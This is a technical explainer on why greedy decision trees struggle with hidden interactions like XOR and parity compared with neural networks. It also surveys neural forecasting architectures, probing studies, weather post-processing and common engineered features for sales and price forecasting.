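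With $n$ rows, the path from the root to a leaf has on average at most $\log_2 n+2$ splits. The chance that a given path includes either useful column is therefore at most

$$\frac{2(\log_2 n+2)}{d-1}$$

On every path that misses both, the expected squared error is at least the variance of the target. Setting the chance equal to $\delta$ gives the theorem that if $n\le 2^{\delta(d-1)/2-2}$, the expected error of a single greedy tree is at least $1-\delta$ times the variance.

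With 101 columns and $\delta=1/2$, the exponent is 23, so training on about 8.4 million rows can still leave half the variance unexplained, even with no noise in the target. With 201 columns, the limit is $2^{48}$ rows, or about 280 trillion.

Removing columns weakens the bound just as fast. With 41 columns, the same guarantee of failure covers only 256 rows. A retail table of 2 million rows needs at least 47 columns before the formula gives any guarantee. Many forecasting tables are long and fairly narrow, so the theorem often does not apply to them.

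The constants in the positive result are also loose. For $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ among 101 columns, again without noise, the guarantee requires about 1.2 million rows. Doubling the number of columns raises that figure by only 3%, because it depends on the number of columns only through a logarithm.

### Forests and boosting

The theorem also gives a weaker bound for averages of greedy trees. Their error is at least $1-\kappa\delta$ times the variance, where $\kappa$ is twice the largest absolute target value divided by the target's standard deviation. For XOR without noise, $\kappa$ is 2, so the bound is zero at $\delta=1/2$. To guarantee that half the variance remains, $\delta$ must be 1/4, which lowers the limit on the number of rows from 8.4 million to about 1,450.

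In a small experiment in *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference*, Mahfoud, Boukachab and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,000 rows to predict the XOR of two binary columns, with irrelevant columns added. Random forests had perfect accuracy with few irrelevant columns and slightly lower accuracy with 20 binary columns in total. Their accuracy dropped much further when the irrelevant columns held random real numbers, which offer many more thresholds to split on. A method that searched over whole trees had perfect accuracy in every case.

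Neither the theorem nor this experiment covers boosting, which can get around the problem by adding up its trees' corrections instead of averaging their predictions. If one tree in ten finds the pair for a given row, a forest's average contains only a tenth of the signal. In boosting, with 101 columns and trees six levels deep, a random path meets $x_1$ or $x_2$ above its last level about 10% of the time, and the next split then picks the other column. At a learning rate of 0.1, 500 trees would make about 50 such corrections for each row and shrink the remaining signal to $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5% of the original. This estimate gives a reason to expect better results from boosting but doesn't guarantee them, because it treats every path as a fresh random draw and ignores the noise that the useless splits add.

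### Weak signals and unbalanced columns

Exact XOR requires perfectly balanced inputs. If trading is busy 70% of the time, series tend to continue their last move overall, so a split on the last move explains 16% of the variance. The tree makes that split first and then splits on the trading column. If trading is busy 55% of the time, the first split explains only 1% of the variance.

Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach (2019), in *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions*, proved a version of this observation for ID3, an early greedy tree algorithm. If the columns are independent and each is 1 with a probability bounded away from one half, ID3 learns parities of up to about $\log d$ columns from a number of rows polynomial in $d$. It learns other functions of equally few columns after a small random change to the column frequencies.

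They conjectured that the result extends to any target that a shallow tree can represent. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) disproved this in *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting*, using a target that works like a lookup table. Some columns encode the address of the column that holds the answer, which is one of many, and each digit of the address is a parity of several columns. The answer columns have the most visible signal, so greedy training splits on them first, although they are useless until the tree has split on the columns that encode the address. The tree grows to a depth exponential in the target's depth. The construction is artificial, but it shows that balanced columns are not the only cause of failure.

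Tan and his coauthors also prove a "soft" version of their result for targets that barely have the property. In $x_1x_2+\alpha x_1$, the small second term lets a tree find $x_1$, but it is indistinguishable from noise until the number of rows is well above $1/\alpha^2$. With $\alpha=0.02$, 101 columns and a noise variance of 1, their bound guarantees that a single tree trained on up to about 310 rows leaves at least half of the XOR term's variance unexplained. In their simulations without noise, with 10 to 50 columns and 128 to 32,768 rows, the number of rows needed to learn pure XOR grew exponentially with the number of columns. Adding $0.02x_1$ removed that growth, although the term accounts for only 0.04% of the variance.

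Most interactions that people describe in words are easier for greedy training to find than XOR. "Sales jump when there is a promotion and it is a weekend" is an AND, which is true only when both conditions hold. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) separates such a product of two 0/1 columns into a main effect of 0.5 for each column and a pure interaction of 0.25. If the columns are independent and balanced, a split on either one explains a third of the variance. For an AND of $s$ such columns, the share is $1/(2^s-1)$, or about 3% for five columns. Greedy training then needs on the order of $2^{2s}$ rows, ignoring smaller factors, while the best tree needs $2^s$. For five columns that is about 1,000 rows against 32, and 1,000 is still a small number by forecasting standards.

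The absolute difference between two lags, $|x_1-x_2|$, is a more awkward case for forecasting. If the lags are evenly spread, as before, a median split on either one has no gain. The best threshold, near 0.15 or 0.85, explains only 3.1% of the variance, so a tree trained on few rows can easily miss the interaction.

### Columns that compete for splits

Hidden pairs also cause trouble in narrow tables if other columns have visible effects. Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, simulated the target

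$$10\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right)+\sum_{j=3}^{6}x_j$$

plus noise, with six independent columns spread evenly between 0 and 1. No threshold on $x_1$ or $x_2$ has any gain at first, while the other four columns have a clear one. A random forest therefore spends its splits on those four, and its error at 1 million rows was higher than that of two modified forests at 5,000.

With 500 rows and tuned settings, the random forest had a mean squared error of 0.52. A model that fitted the four simple columns perfectly and ignored the product would have 0.69. Interaction Forests, which can split on two columns at once, reached 0.15. Random Split Random Forests, which make some splits at random before choosing one by its gain, reached 0.20. Limiting each split of an ordinary forest to a random subset of the columns, the usual way to vary its trees, did not solve the problem in this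 simulation. Boosting was not tested. Its earlier trees would fit the effects of the four simple columns, leaving less of those effects in the errors that later trees fit.

### Networks on the same problem

Two hidden units are enough to represent XOR. If $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, then

$$x_1x_2=\sigma(x_1+x_2)+\sigma(-x_1-x_2)-1$$

Each unit receives both columns at once, so the network does not need to choose one before the other. It must still find the right weights among $d$ columns, and whether it does depends on how it is trained.

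Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz introduced the merged staircase property in 2022 to study networks in the mean-field regime, where a very wide network with one hidden layer takes very small training steps and uses each row once. If the number of steps is proportional to $d$, such a network learns functions that have the property, apart from exceptional weights on their terms. It fails on functions that lack the property because it gets stuck near a saddle point, a flat region of the error surface where the gradient is close to zero. In this regime, the same property limits both networks and greedy trees.

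Networks trained in more ordinary ways get past it. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proves that a network with one hidden layer learns XOR from a number of rows proportional to $d$, up to logarithmic factors, when both layers train together on small batches. Early in training, a small fraction of units happen to pick up the right pair of columns, and the weights on those units then grow until they dominate the output. For parities of $k$ columns, *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) proves that about $d^{k-1}$ rows are enough with a variant of gradient descent that uses only the signs of the gradients.

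A conjecture by Abbe and colleagues from 2023 would complete the comparison. They define a function's leap as the largest number of new columns that any term must bring in, under the best ordering of the terms. Functions with the merged staircase property have a leap of 1, and a parity of $k$ columns has a leap of $k$. They conjecture that networks with one hidden layer need about $d^{\max(k-1,1)}$ rows for a leap of $k$:

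| Target | Rows for a greedy tree | Rows for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Leap of 1, using $s$ columns | about $2^s\log d$ | about $d$ (conjectured) |
| XOR of two columns | exponential in $d$ | about $d$ (proved sufficient) |
| Parity of $k\ge3$ columns | exponential in $d$ | about $d^{k-1}$ (proved sufficient) |

If the conjecture is right, trees do better than networks in the first row, because useless columns barely increase the number of training rows they need. The advantage becomes large only in wide tables. For $s=3$ and 101 columns, ignoring constants, trees need 37 training rows and networks need 101. For 10,000 columns, trees need 74 and networks need 10,000. A forecasting table with a hundred columns and a million rows has far more than either needs. It also has far more than a network needs for XOR, or for parities of three columns, which would take about 10,000 rows by the same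 count.

Experiments broadly agree with the table. *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023) tests models on artificial data with more and more irrelevant columns. When the positive cases formed a ring in two columns, each column alone gave some signal, and random forests identified both among 2,048 columns, while every other model was close to guessing beyond 32. On XOR the networks did better overall, and LassoNet, a network that also selects columns, scored above 90% with up to 512 columns. *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks* (2020) calls XOR of two columns "very simple" for networks and focuses on parities of three to five columns, where training often gets stuck.

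Pretraining can reduce the need for data further. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) trained TabPFN-v2, a version of the tabular foundation model described earlier, on the parity of all ten columns of a table. It predicted more than 99% of held-out cases correctly from 127 of the 1,024 possible rows. Because the model had already been pretrained on a vast number of synthetic tables, this result is not evidence about networks trained from scratch.

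Networks seem to do better because each hidden unit can respond to several columns from the start. Gradient descent alone does not explain their advantage. *MotherTree* (Wang and Johansson, 2026) compared methods for training single trees of depth five, including some that adjust all the splits together by gradient descent. When the target was the parity of five columns and the table had no other columns, the gradient-trained trees did worse than greedy ones.

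### How often this matters in real tables

Adding the product $x_1x_2$ as a column removes the obstacle, since one split on it explains all the variance. Someone who doesn't know which pair matters could add every pairwise product. With 101 columns there are 5,050 pairs, but the number of rows needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of columns, so the extra candidates require little more data. They do require much more computation, because each split must scan about 50 times as many columns. Pairwise products also don't help with a parity of three columns.

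Wang and Johansson provide some evidence on how often greedy search hurts trees in practice. On 64 real classification data sets with at most 1,000 training rows, they compared greedy trees with DL8.5, an algorithm that searches for the tree with the lowest training error. They measured accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 200 rows, the greedy trees averaged 0.670 on the two-class tasks from TabArena and DL8.5 averaged 0.604. Greedy trees also led on the other three groups of tasks. If hidden parities were common, the full search should have gained from finding them, but searching for the lowest training error also overfits small samples, which could have hidden such a gain. In the same paper's artificial parity tasks, where the extra columns were noisy copies of the answer, most tree methods got much worse once the trees had no extra depth to use on the copies.

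Other evidence suggests some benefit from considering pairs of columns. Blum and colleagues cite a large study on real data in which Interaction Forests predicted better than ordinary random forests. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) used parity as a model of tabular learning and applied its findings to 16 real tables. Very wide networks whose units each started with only a few connections learned more from small samples than standard networks did. These units start out somewhat like small trees, which use only a few columns at a time.

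None of these studies used forecasting data. In most forecasting tables, the common effects have a direction, so greedy training can detect them. The start of a promotion raises sales and its end lowers them, so today's and yesterday's promotion flags each have their own effect. Promotions also run on far fewer than half of all days, so the flags lack the balance that makes XOR undetectable by a single split. Even if sales depended only on whether the two flags differed, and each flag were independently on 10% of the time, a split on either one would explain 39% of the variance in sales.

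Hidden pairs are more plausible where a regime reverses the effect of another variable, as in the trading example, or where the target depends on the size of a change but not its direction, as in volatility forecasts. An analyst who suspects the first can add the product of the two variables as a column, and one who suspects the second can add the absolute change. A neural forecaster may learn either one without the added column if it has enough rows.

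## How neural forecasters build features from raw history

Many of the variables that neural forecasters learn from the raw history have a close counterpart among the columns that analysts add by hand.

### From a window to variables

Take item A's first week, 4, 3, 5, 4, 8, 10 and 8 units, as the window $x$. A first layer applies many hidden units of the kind described earlier to all seven values at once:

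$$z=\sigma(Wx+b)$$

Each row of $W$ holds the weights of one hidden unit. Before the non-linear function $\sigma$ acts, weights of 1/7 give the 7-day mean, 6.0, and weights of 1 and −1 on neighboring days give a difference. A weight of 6/7 on Monday and −1/7 on the other six days gives −2, the seasonal contrast between Monday and the week's average. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, count moving averages among the first statistical forecasting methods, from the early 20th century. A person has to pick the length of a moving average, whereas training a network can produce an uneven average that nobody would have thought to try. Training can also fit noise, since a unit that takes in 336 past values has 336 weights to estimate.

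Those weights belong to fixed positions in the window. A convolution slides one short set of weights along it instead:

$$c_t=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}w_j\,x_{t-j}+b\Big)$$

With $k=2$, weights of 1 and −1, and a $\sigma$ that replaces negative numbers with zero, the outputs for item A are 0, 2, 0, 4, 2 and 0, which are the daily rises. Their maximum, 4, is the largest one-day rise of the week, whichever day it fell on. An analyst can supply this maximum as a column. Without it, a tree has to learn the pattern separately for each of the six pairs of neighboring days.

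A recurrent network processes the window in order and updates a state at each step:

$$h_t=\tanh(Ux_t+Vh_{t-1}+b)$$

Without the $\tanh$ and the constant, and with weights of $\alpha$ on the new value and $1-\alpha$ on the old state, the recurrent update becomes exponential smoothing, $h_t=\alpha x_t+(1-\alpha)h_{t-1}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a starting state of 4, the state after Sunday is 8.0, well above the plain mean of 6.0 because recent days count for more. Gated recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, in effect compute a new $\alpha$ at every step from the current inputs. If the gate closes on price-cut days, the state leaves out the 11 and 10 units sold at the lower price and is 6.5 after Wednesday instead of 7.4. Retail analysts build much the same feature by hand when they average only the days without a promotion.

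Attention compares the current situation with each earlier stretch of history. It computes a query vector $q$ for the present, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for each stretch $i$, all with learned weights:

$$o=\sum_i a_i v_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the keys. Suppose the shop is about to cut the price on a Monday, and the history holds three earlier Mondays with sales of 11, 4 and 5, the first at a reduced price. If the scores in the exponent are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the output is 9.6 units. The corresponding engineered feature averages sales over past days that match the forecast day on chosen criteria, whereas attention learns the criteria during training.

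### The Temporal Fusion Transformer

Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, combined most of these operations in one network. Their design, usually called TFT, separates three kinds of input. Static inputs, such as the item and the store, never change. Observed inputs, such as sales, exist only up to today, and known inputs, such as the calendar and planned promotions, extend over the forecast period. To forecast item A, the network proceeds as follows:

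1. It turns every input on every day into a vector of the same length, using a linear map for numbers and a learned vector for labels such as the item.
2. For each day it computes weights over the inputs that sum to 1, and adds up the vectors with those weights. The weights depend on that day's inputs and on the static ones, so price can count for more on some days, or for some items, than for others.
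3. An LSTM processes the past days in order. Another LSTM continues from its final state through the forecast days, using the known inputs. The static inputs set the starting state.
4. After mixing in the static information again, the network uses attention to let each forecast day draw on all earlier days.
5. A linear map turns the result into the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for each forecast day.

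Gates control how much each step contributes:

$$\text{GLU}(\gamma)=s(W_4\gamma+b_4)\odot(W_5\gamma+b_5)$$

The function $s$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. When the first factor is close to 0, the step adds almost nothing to its input, so training can switch off parts of the network on small or noisy data sets.

The LSTM's states are a learned representation in the strict sense used so far. They feed the attention layer and also bypass it to reach the output, so two later parts of the model reuse the same variables.

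TFT's median forecasts had a 7% lower loss on average than those of the next best model across electricity load, road traffic, grocery sales and stock-market volatility. The competitors were statistical and neural models, and none were boosted trees. Lim and colleagues also tested TFT with one component removed at a time. Removing either the LSTMs or the input-dependent attention raised the loss on the 90% quantile by more than 6% on average, and by more than 20% on some data sets. Removing the input weights of step 2 raised it by about 4%. These figures probably overstate the full network's advantage, because the reduced versions kept the settings tuned for it. The benefit also varied by data set, and on electricity the median forecasts improved without the LSTMs.

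Lim and colleagues tested attention by replacing the computed weights with a trainable matrix that was the same for every input. That is close to a fixed weighting of lags, so the loss of accuracy measures how much the network gained by varying its weights with the input.

The patterns that TFT learned look like ones forecasters already know. Its attention peaked at daily intervals on electricity and traffic. On grocery sales it had weaker weekly peaks and gave the most weight to the last few days. On volatility it spread evenly over the past year, which Lim and colleagues compare to a moving average. They suggest that developers use such patterns to design features. On the electricity data, the hour of the day had a median weight of 0.46 among the past inputs, compared with 0.36 for past consumption, and a tree-based model can use the hour directly as a column.

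Attention differed most clearly from a fixed feature column in the S&P 500 series. It was spread evenly in calm periods but concentrated on sharp changes in trend around the 2008 financial crisis. A single rolling average cannot change its weights this way, but a tree could switch between several averages if it also had a column indicating turbulence.

### PatchTST and the problem of covariates

Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, took a simpler route with PatchTST, a transformer, meaning a network built from attention layers. It first subtracts the window's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and it reverses both steps after forecasting. Subtracting the mean is also the repair that more than halved a regression tree's error on M4's yearly series. PatchTST then cuts the window into overlapping patches of 16 values, each starting 8 values after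 the last. With a window of 336 values and some padding at the end, this gives 42 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector and adds a learned marker for its position:

$$x_d=W_px_p+W_{\text{pos}}$$

The columns of $x_p$ are the patches, so each row of $W_p$ holds the weights for a sum over 16 neighboring values, and the same weights apply at every position, as in a convolution. Several layers follow, each applying attention across the patches and then a small feed-forward network to each patch separately. A final linear map turns the vectors of all 42 patches into the whole forecast at once.

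PatchTST shares its weights across series but forecasts each series from its own history alone, and its design has no input for covariates. It therefore cannot anticipate next week's price cut on item A, which a tree-based model can receive as a single feature column.

Later patch-based designs add covariates. TimeXer keeps the patches and adds one vector for each covariate series, plus a summary vector for the target series that collects information from the covariates through attention. *Expert System for Bitcoin Forecasting* (2025) uses TimeXer to include global liquidity in a price forecast. In Chronos-2, a pretrained forecaster, covariates enter as additional patched series, and attention links the series at each point in time. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) report in *Chronos-2* that TFT was still the leading neural model among those fitted separately to each task on *fev-bench*,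 ahead of PatchTST.

### The linear map that beat the transformers

None of this machinery is worth much if a simpler rule forecasts as well, and in 2022 one did. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested a model with no hidden layer:

$$\hat y = Wx$$

In the linear model $\hat y = Wx$, $x$ holds the past values of one series, $\hat y$ holds all its forecasts, and every series shares the matrix $W$. The DLinear variant splits the window into a 25-step moving average and a remainder, applies a separate linear map to each, and adds the results. The NLinear variant subtracts the window's last value before applying the map and adds it back afterwards.

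The comparison covered nine data sets and the leading transformers of the time. FEDformer was the strongest of these overall. The table gives some of the mean squared errors for forecasts 96 steps ahead, along with a rule that simply repeats the last value:

| Data set | DLinear | FEDformer | Repeat last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
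| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 |
| ETTh1 (power transformers) | 0.375 | 0.376 | 1.295 |

The best linear variant beat the transformers on all nine data sets, but no single variant did so on every one. On ETTh2, forecasting 720 steps ahead, DLinear had an error of 0.605, compared with 0.463 for FEDformer and 0.394 for NLinear. On the related ETTh1 data, FEDformer came close to the linear models. On exchange rates, every transformer had a higher error than a forecast that repeats the last value.

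The linear models used 336 past values, while the transformers used only 96. Zeng and colleagues defended this by showing that longer windows left the transformers' errors unchanged or increased them. Nie and colleagues later ran three of those transformers with six window lengths each and kept the best results to avoid underrating the models. PatchTST's errors were still about 20% lower.

Zeng and colleagues also tested what the transformers had learned. When they shuffled the order of the past values, the linear model's error on exchange rates rose by 27%, while three transformers' errors changed by about 0.1%, so the transformers' forecasts there hardly depended on the order of events. On ETTh1, shuffling raised the error by 81% for the linear model and 73% for FEDformer, but by only 2% for Informer, an earlier transformer. They then simplified Informer in stages on ETTh1 at 96 steps.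 Replacing attention with linear layers lowered its error from 0.865 to 0.613, removing the remaining blocks lowered it to 0.454, and a single linear layer reached 0.400. For these models, the learned variables did not improve accuracy, and on some data they reduced it.

DLinear is evidence that a good weighted sum of many past values can forecast well on these data sets. This does not count in favor of trees, because axis-aligned splits reproduce a linear map over 336 lags inefficiently. Whether a boosted tree can do as well depends on the analyst supplying suitable sums as columns, and Zeng and colleagues did not test a boosted tree.

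*Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) finds that linear maps learn periodic patterns well but generally struggle with signals that do not repeat, or with several series whose periods differ. All the series share one matrix, so weights that suit a daily cycle may work poorly for another cycle.

### What later models added

PatchTST restored some of the advantage of networks with hidden layers. It generally beat the linear model DLinear, most clearly on the larger data sets. On the traffic data, which has 862 series, Nie and colleagues report an error of 0.367 for 96-step forecasts, about 10% lower than DLinear's 0.410. Normalization is unlikely to explain the gap, since NLinear also corrects for the level of the window and scored 0.410. Patching explains much of it, since the same network without patches had an error of 0.397 on the same window of 336 values.

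Smaller models have since matched or approached the transformers. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) reports that plain feed-forward networks that process each series separately match or beat elaborate transformers in long-term forecasting. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) surveys about 35 lightweight forecasters and finds that models with hundreds to tens of thousands of parameters remain competitive on the standard benchmarks. The smallest are linear maps with extra restrictions, such as keeping only low frequencies or folding the series at its known period. In one of Zeng and colleagues' settings, DLinear had about 140,000 parameters and FEDformer had 20.7 million. Linear models also performed best in a temperature-forecasting test, *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge* (2025), where NLinear had a squared error of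 0.522 and a standard transformer had 1.437. However, the transformers in that test all predate PatchTST.

These benchmarks suit simple models because most of their series have strong daily or weekly cycles, and the usual test supplies no prices, promotions or other covariates. Learned variables may help more on commercial data. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026), which uses data from a production marketplace, the two most accurate methods by mean RMSSE were DeepAR, a recurrent network, at 0.806 and N-HiTS, another neural forecaster, at 0.809. An exponentially weighted three-month average scored 0.850. DeepAR's error was about 5% lower than that of this hand-made smoothing rule, but part of the gain may come from training on all series at once, which the smoothing rule does not do, rather than from the recurrent state.

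### What forecasting networks represent internally

Accuracy scores show only that a network works. To find out which variables it computes, researchers freeze the trained network and fit a simple linear model, called a probe, that predicts some property of the input from its internal activations.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, probed PatchTST on eight data sets for 15 properties of its patches. Right after the first linear map, a probe could tell with 95% to nearly 100% accuracy whether a patch rises, which is unsurprising because the direction is the sign of a difference between two values. The variance, the roughness (the average squared step between neighboring values), and the evenness of the frequency spectrum were much harder to read at that point. Probes sorted each of these into four equally common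 classes with 28% to 55% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%. The next layer raised the average accuracy on these three properties by 26.7 percentage points, with 20.4 from the feed-forward block and 6.4 from attention.

A neural forecaster needs a non-linear step to compute variance, because variance involves squares and no weighted sum of the values can produce it. Variance is also difficult for a tree to capture from raw lags, so analysts add a rolling standard deviation as a feature.

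When Kim and Kim trained PatchTST without attention, so that patches could interact only in the final linear map, the probes did as well as before, and the forecast error rose by 2.0% on average and by at most 5.4% on any data set. Removing attention from a network already trained with it raised the error by 14.4%, mainly because the other layers had adapted to its output. On these data sets, the rest of the network can mostly replace what attention contributes by retrieving similar stretches of history.

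Patch size mattered more. With a single value per patch, the feed-forward block's contribution fell from 20.4 points to 2.3, because one value has no variance or roughness to compute. The transformers of 2022 also used one time step per token, the unit that attention works on, which may partly explain why they did so badly. Kim and Kim caution that the comparison is incomplete because the older models mixed several series in each token.

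Probes can show that a network's activations contain information, but not whether the forecast depends on it. Kim and Kim tried erasing single properties from the activations, but this removed 33% to 94% of the 128 dimensions, and the test was inconclusive. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) made more targeted changes to a PatchTST with a single narrow layer, which performed about as well as the published deeper versions. He decomposed its activations into candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features. Amplifying the ten most active features fivefold shifted the forecasts by only about 0.03 on series scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Giving the autoencoder eight times as many candidate features changed the forecast error by 0.2% on average. Switching off the whole layer, however, raised the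 error in most settings. Yıldırım concludes that the standard benchmarks may not require rich combinations of features, which would help explain why linear models stay competitive.

Features seem to have more influence in models pretrained on many sources. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) finds frequency features in the early layers of the forecaster Chronos and features that detect sudden changes in the middle layers. It reports that the change detectors are critical to the model's output. *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility* (2026) shows that a transformer can also track a quantity that never appears in its input. In simulated series whose volatility followed a hidden cycle, a linear probe could recover the coming volatility from the transformer's activations.

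Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, compared internal activations directly with engineered features. They probed Toto, a network pretrained on server-monitoring data, for labels such as the type of metric and how often the system records it. The alternatives included boosted trees on 15 engineered features and networks trained on the raw window. Scores are averages of F1, for which 1 is perfect:

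| Label | Probe on Toto | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Recording frequency | 0.766 | 0.633 (network) |
| Type of metric | 0.545 | 0.498 (boosted trees) |
| Area of application | 0.484 | 0.482 (boosted trees) |
| Number of series in the group | 0.471 | 0.961 (network) |

Toto was pretrained on a large outside collection, while the alternatives learned from 500 series. Given that advantage, its lead over the boosted trees on the type of metric is modest. Mavani and colleagues swapped part of Toto's internal state with that of another series that was about to become erratic. The probe's reading moved as intended, but the forecasts did not consistently become more erratic than after a swap with a random series.

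Researchers can only probe for properties that already have a name, and any named property with a formula could be an engineered column. If networks gain accuracy from variables that nobody has described, probing studies would mostly miss them.

### Weather maps and radar images

Analysts have decades of practice choosing feature columns for sales histories, but they have no comparable list for images. A 64-by-64-cell radar map has 4,096 values, and the meaning of each depends on its neighbors and on where the rain was a few minutes earlier.

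Suppose a tree must tell which way a shower is moving around a ring of 100 radar cells. The shower fills exactly one cell, and by the next scan it has moved one cell clockwise or counterclockwise with equal probability. The usual summary columns, such as average rainfall, maximum rainfall and rainy area, are identical in both cases. A table of all 200 raw values from the two scans does contain the answer, but as with XOR, splitting on any single value gives a greedy tree no gain. Even if the tree makes the right split by luck, it settles the direction only for the 1% of rows in which the shower started in the cell it split on. A complete tree needs about 200 leaves.

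A convolution over the two scans needs one filter. It gives a weight of 1 to a cell in the earlier scan and to the next cell clockwise in the later scan, then subtracts 1. After negative outputs are set to zero, the outputs around the ring sum to 1 if the shower moved clockwise and 0 otherwise. Every training row helps to fit the same two weights. The advantage comes from sharing weights across positions, because a network without that sharing would also have to learn each position separately. A column for the movement of the rain's center would remove the advantage, but someone has to think of that column, and real rain splits, merges and grows.

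Many practical weather forecasts, however, start from the output of a physics-based model rather than from raw images. The model has already turned the observations into predicted temperature, wind and rain on a grid, and the remaining job is to correct its errors at particular places. Iwase and Takenawa (2026), in *Improvements to the post-processing of weather forecasts using machine learning*, studied this for 18 sites in Japan, up to 39 hours ahead. They trained on data from 2019 to 2021, with about 110,000 rows per site, chose settings on 2022 and tested on 2023.

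Their LightGBM models used two sets of columns. One had 62 columns: the physics model's values at the nearest grid cell, plus the lead time, month and hour. The other added the surrounding cells, in a square of roughly 50 kilometers, by making every cell's value a separate column. This gave 5,702 columns, and dropping near-duplicates left between 236 and 869, depending on the site. For comparison they reproduced a convolutional network from 2022 that takes in a field of 64 by 64 cells, about 300 kilometers across, and forecasts only temperature. The table gives root mean squared errors on the test year:

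| Method | Temperature (°C) | Wind (m/s) | Rain in 3 hours (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics model, uncorrected | 1.811 | 1.999 | 2.759 |
| Weather agency's own correction | 1.394 | 1.237 | 2.726 |
| Feed-forward network, nearest cell | 1.485 | 1.175 | 2.439 |
| LightGBM, nearest cell | 1.368 | 1.075 | 2.387 |
| LightGBM, surrounding cells | 1.341 | 1.053 | 2.358 |
| LightGBM, surrounding cells, tuned | 1.335 | 1.052 | 2.344 |
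| Convolutional network, whole field | 1.501 | – | – |

LightGBM did best on all three variables, and most of its improvement came from the nearest cell. Before tuning, it lowered the temperature error by 0.470 °C, of which the surrounding cells accounted for only 0.027 °C. One of the columns from the physics model is already a forecast of the target, so LightGBM has little left to interpret in the rest of the map, whereas a radar image includes no such forecast.

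The convolutional network's poor result is weak evidence against networks that use whole fields. It received seven maps for a single time, covering temperature, pressure and wind. The LightGBM models also had humidity, cloud cover, solar radiation, two earlier hours, the month and the hour of day. Iwase and Takenawa kept the older network's design to reproduce it faithfully and did not search for a better one. They note that the original beat the weather agency's correction in the Kanto region around Tokyo, whereas their reproduction did worse than that correction across the 18 sites. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same variables and tuning effort.

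LightGBM had the lowest average rain error but was also weaker on heavy rain. When at least 10 mm fell in three hours, it forecast that amount 24% of the time, compared with 41% for the agency's correction. At 15 mm, the figures were 14% and 36%. Squared error favors forecasts near the average, and heavy rain is rare. Iwase and Takenawa then trained LightGBM with a loss designed for data with many zeros and gave more weight to rows with heavy rain. With the same input columns, detection rose to 40% at 10 mm and 27% at 15 mm.

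## Engineered features and how much of the gap they close

LightGBM did well on the Japanese weather data partly because one of the columns was a forecast of the target. Sales and load tables rarely have such a column, so analysts build useful features from the history, and most of them build similar ones.

### The columns that do most of the work

The table shows eight common columns for day 8, the Monday when the shop cuts the price of item A. For the group average, we assume that A and B belong to one product group.

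| Column | Item A | Item B | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 1 | 8 | 0 | The latest level |
| Lag 7 | 4 | 0 | The level on the same weekday |
| Mean of last 7 days | 6.0 | 1.0 | The level with daily noise averaged out |
| Standard deviation of last 7 days | 2.4 | 1.6 | How far sales stray from that level |
| Weekday | Mon | Mon | The position in the weekly cycle |
| Price divided by highest recent price | 0.75 | 1.00 | The discount, on one scale for all items |
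| 7-day mean over the product group | 3.5 | 3.5 | Demand for similar items |
| Days since last sale | 1 | 2 | Whether the item is slow or out of stock |

The right lags and window lengths depend on the process being forecast. *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting* (2026), which forecasts river floods with XGBoost, uses lags to capture the basin's recent state and rolling statistics to capture its trend and variability. The number of useful lags depends on how quickly the basin responds to rain. The paper's rainfall windows cover only two and five time steps. *MoDE-Boost* (2026) forecasts demand for shared vehicles from lags of 1, 5, 15 and 60 minutes and one day, along with rolling means and maximums.

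*Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) uses a typical set of engineered features for electricity prices in three Indian markets. Each market has 13 feature columns: three lags, a 7-day mean and standard deviation, a 28-day median, the 7-day mean minus the 28-day mean (which shows whether prices have been rising), and six columns on daily levels and how often very high prices occurred.

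The Indian price model also has ten time and calendar columns, including a holiday flag and the time of day as a sine and cosine pair:

$$\sin\frac{2\pi h}{24},\qquad \cos\frac{2\pi h}{24}$$

This encoding places 23:00 next to midnight. A tree splitting on the plain hour $h$ needs two thresholds to isolate the period from 22:00 to 02:00, and puts the two halves in separate leaves. A single threshold of 0.8 on the cosine isolates the whole period. *From Tables to Time* (2025) relies almost entirely on time columns. It gives the pretrained table model TabPFN-v2 a running index, calendar columns with this encoding, similar columns for the strongest cycles in each series, and any covariates with known future values.

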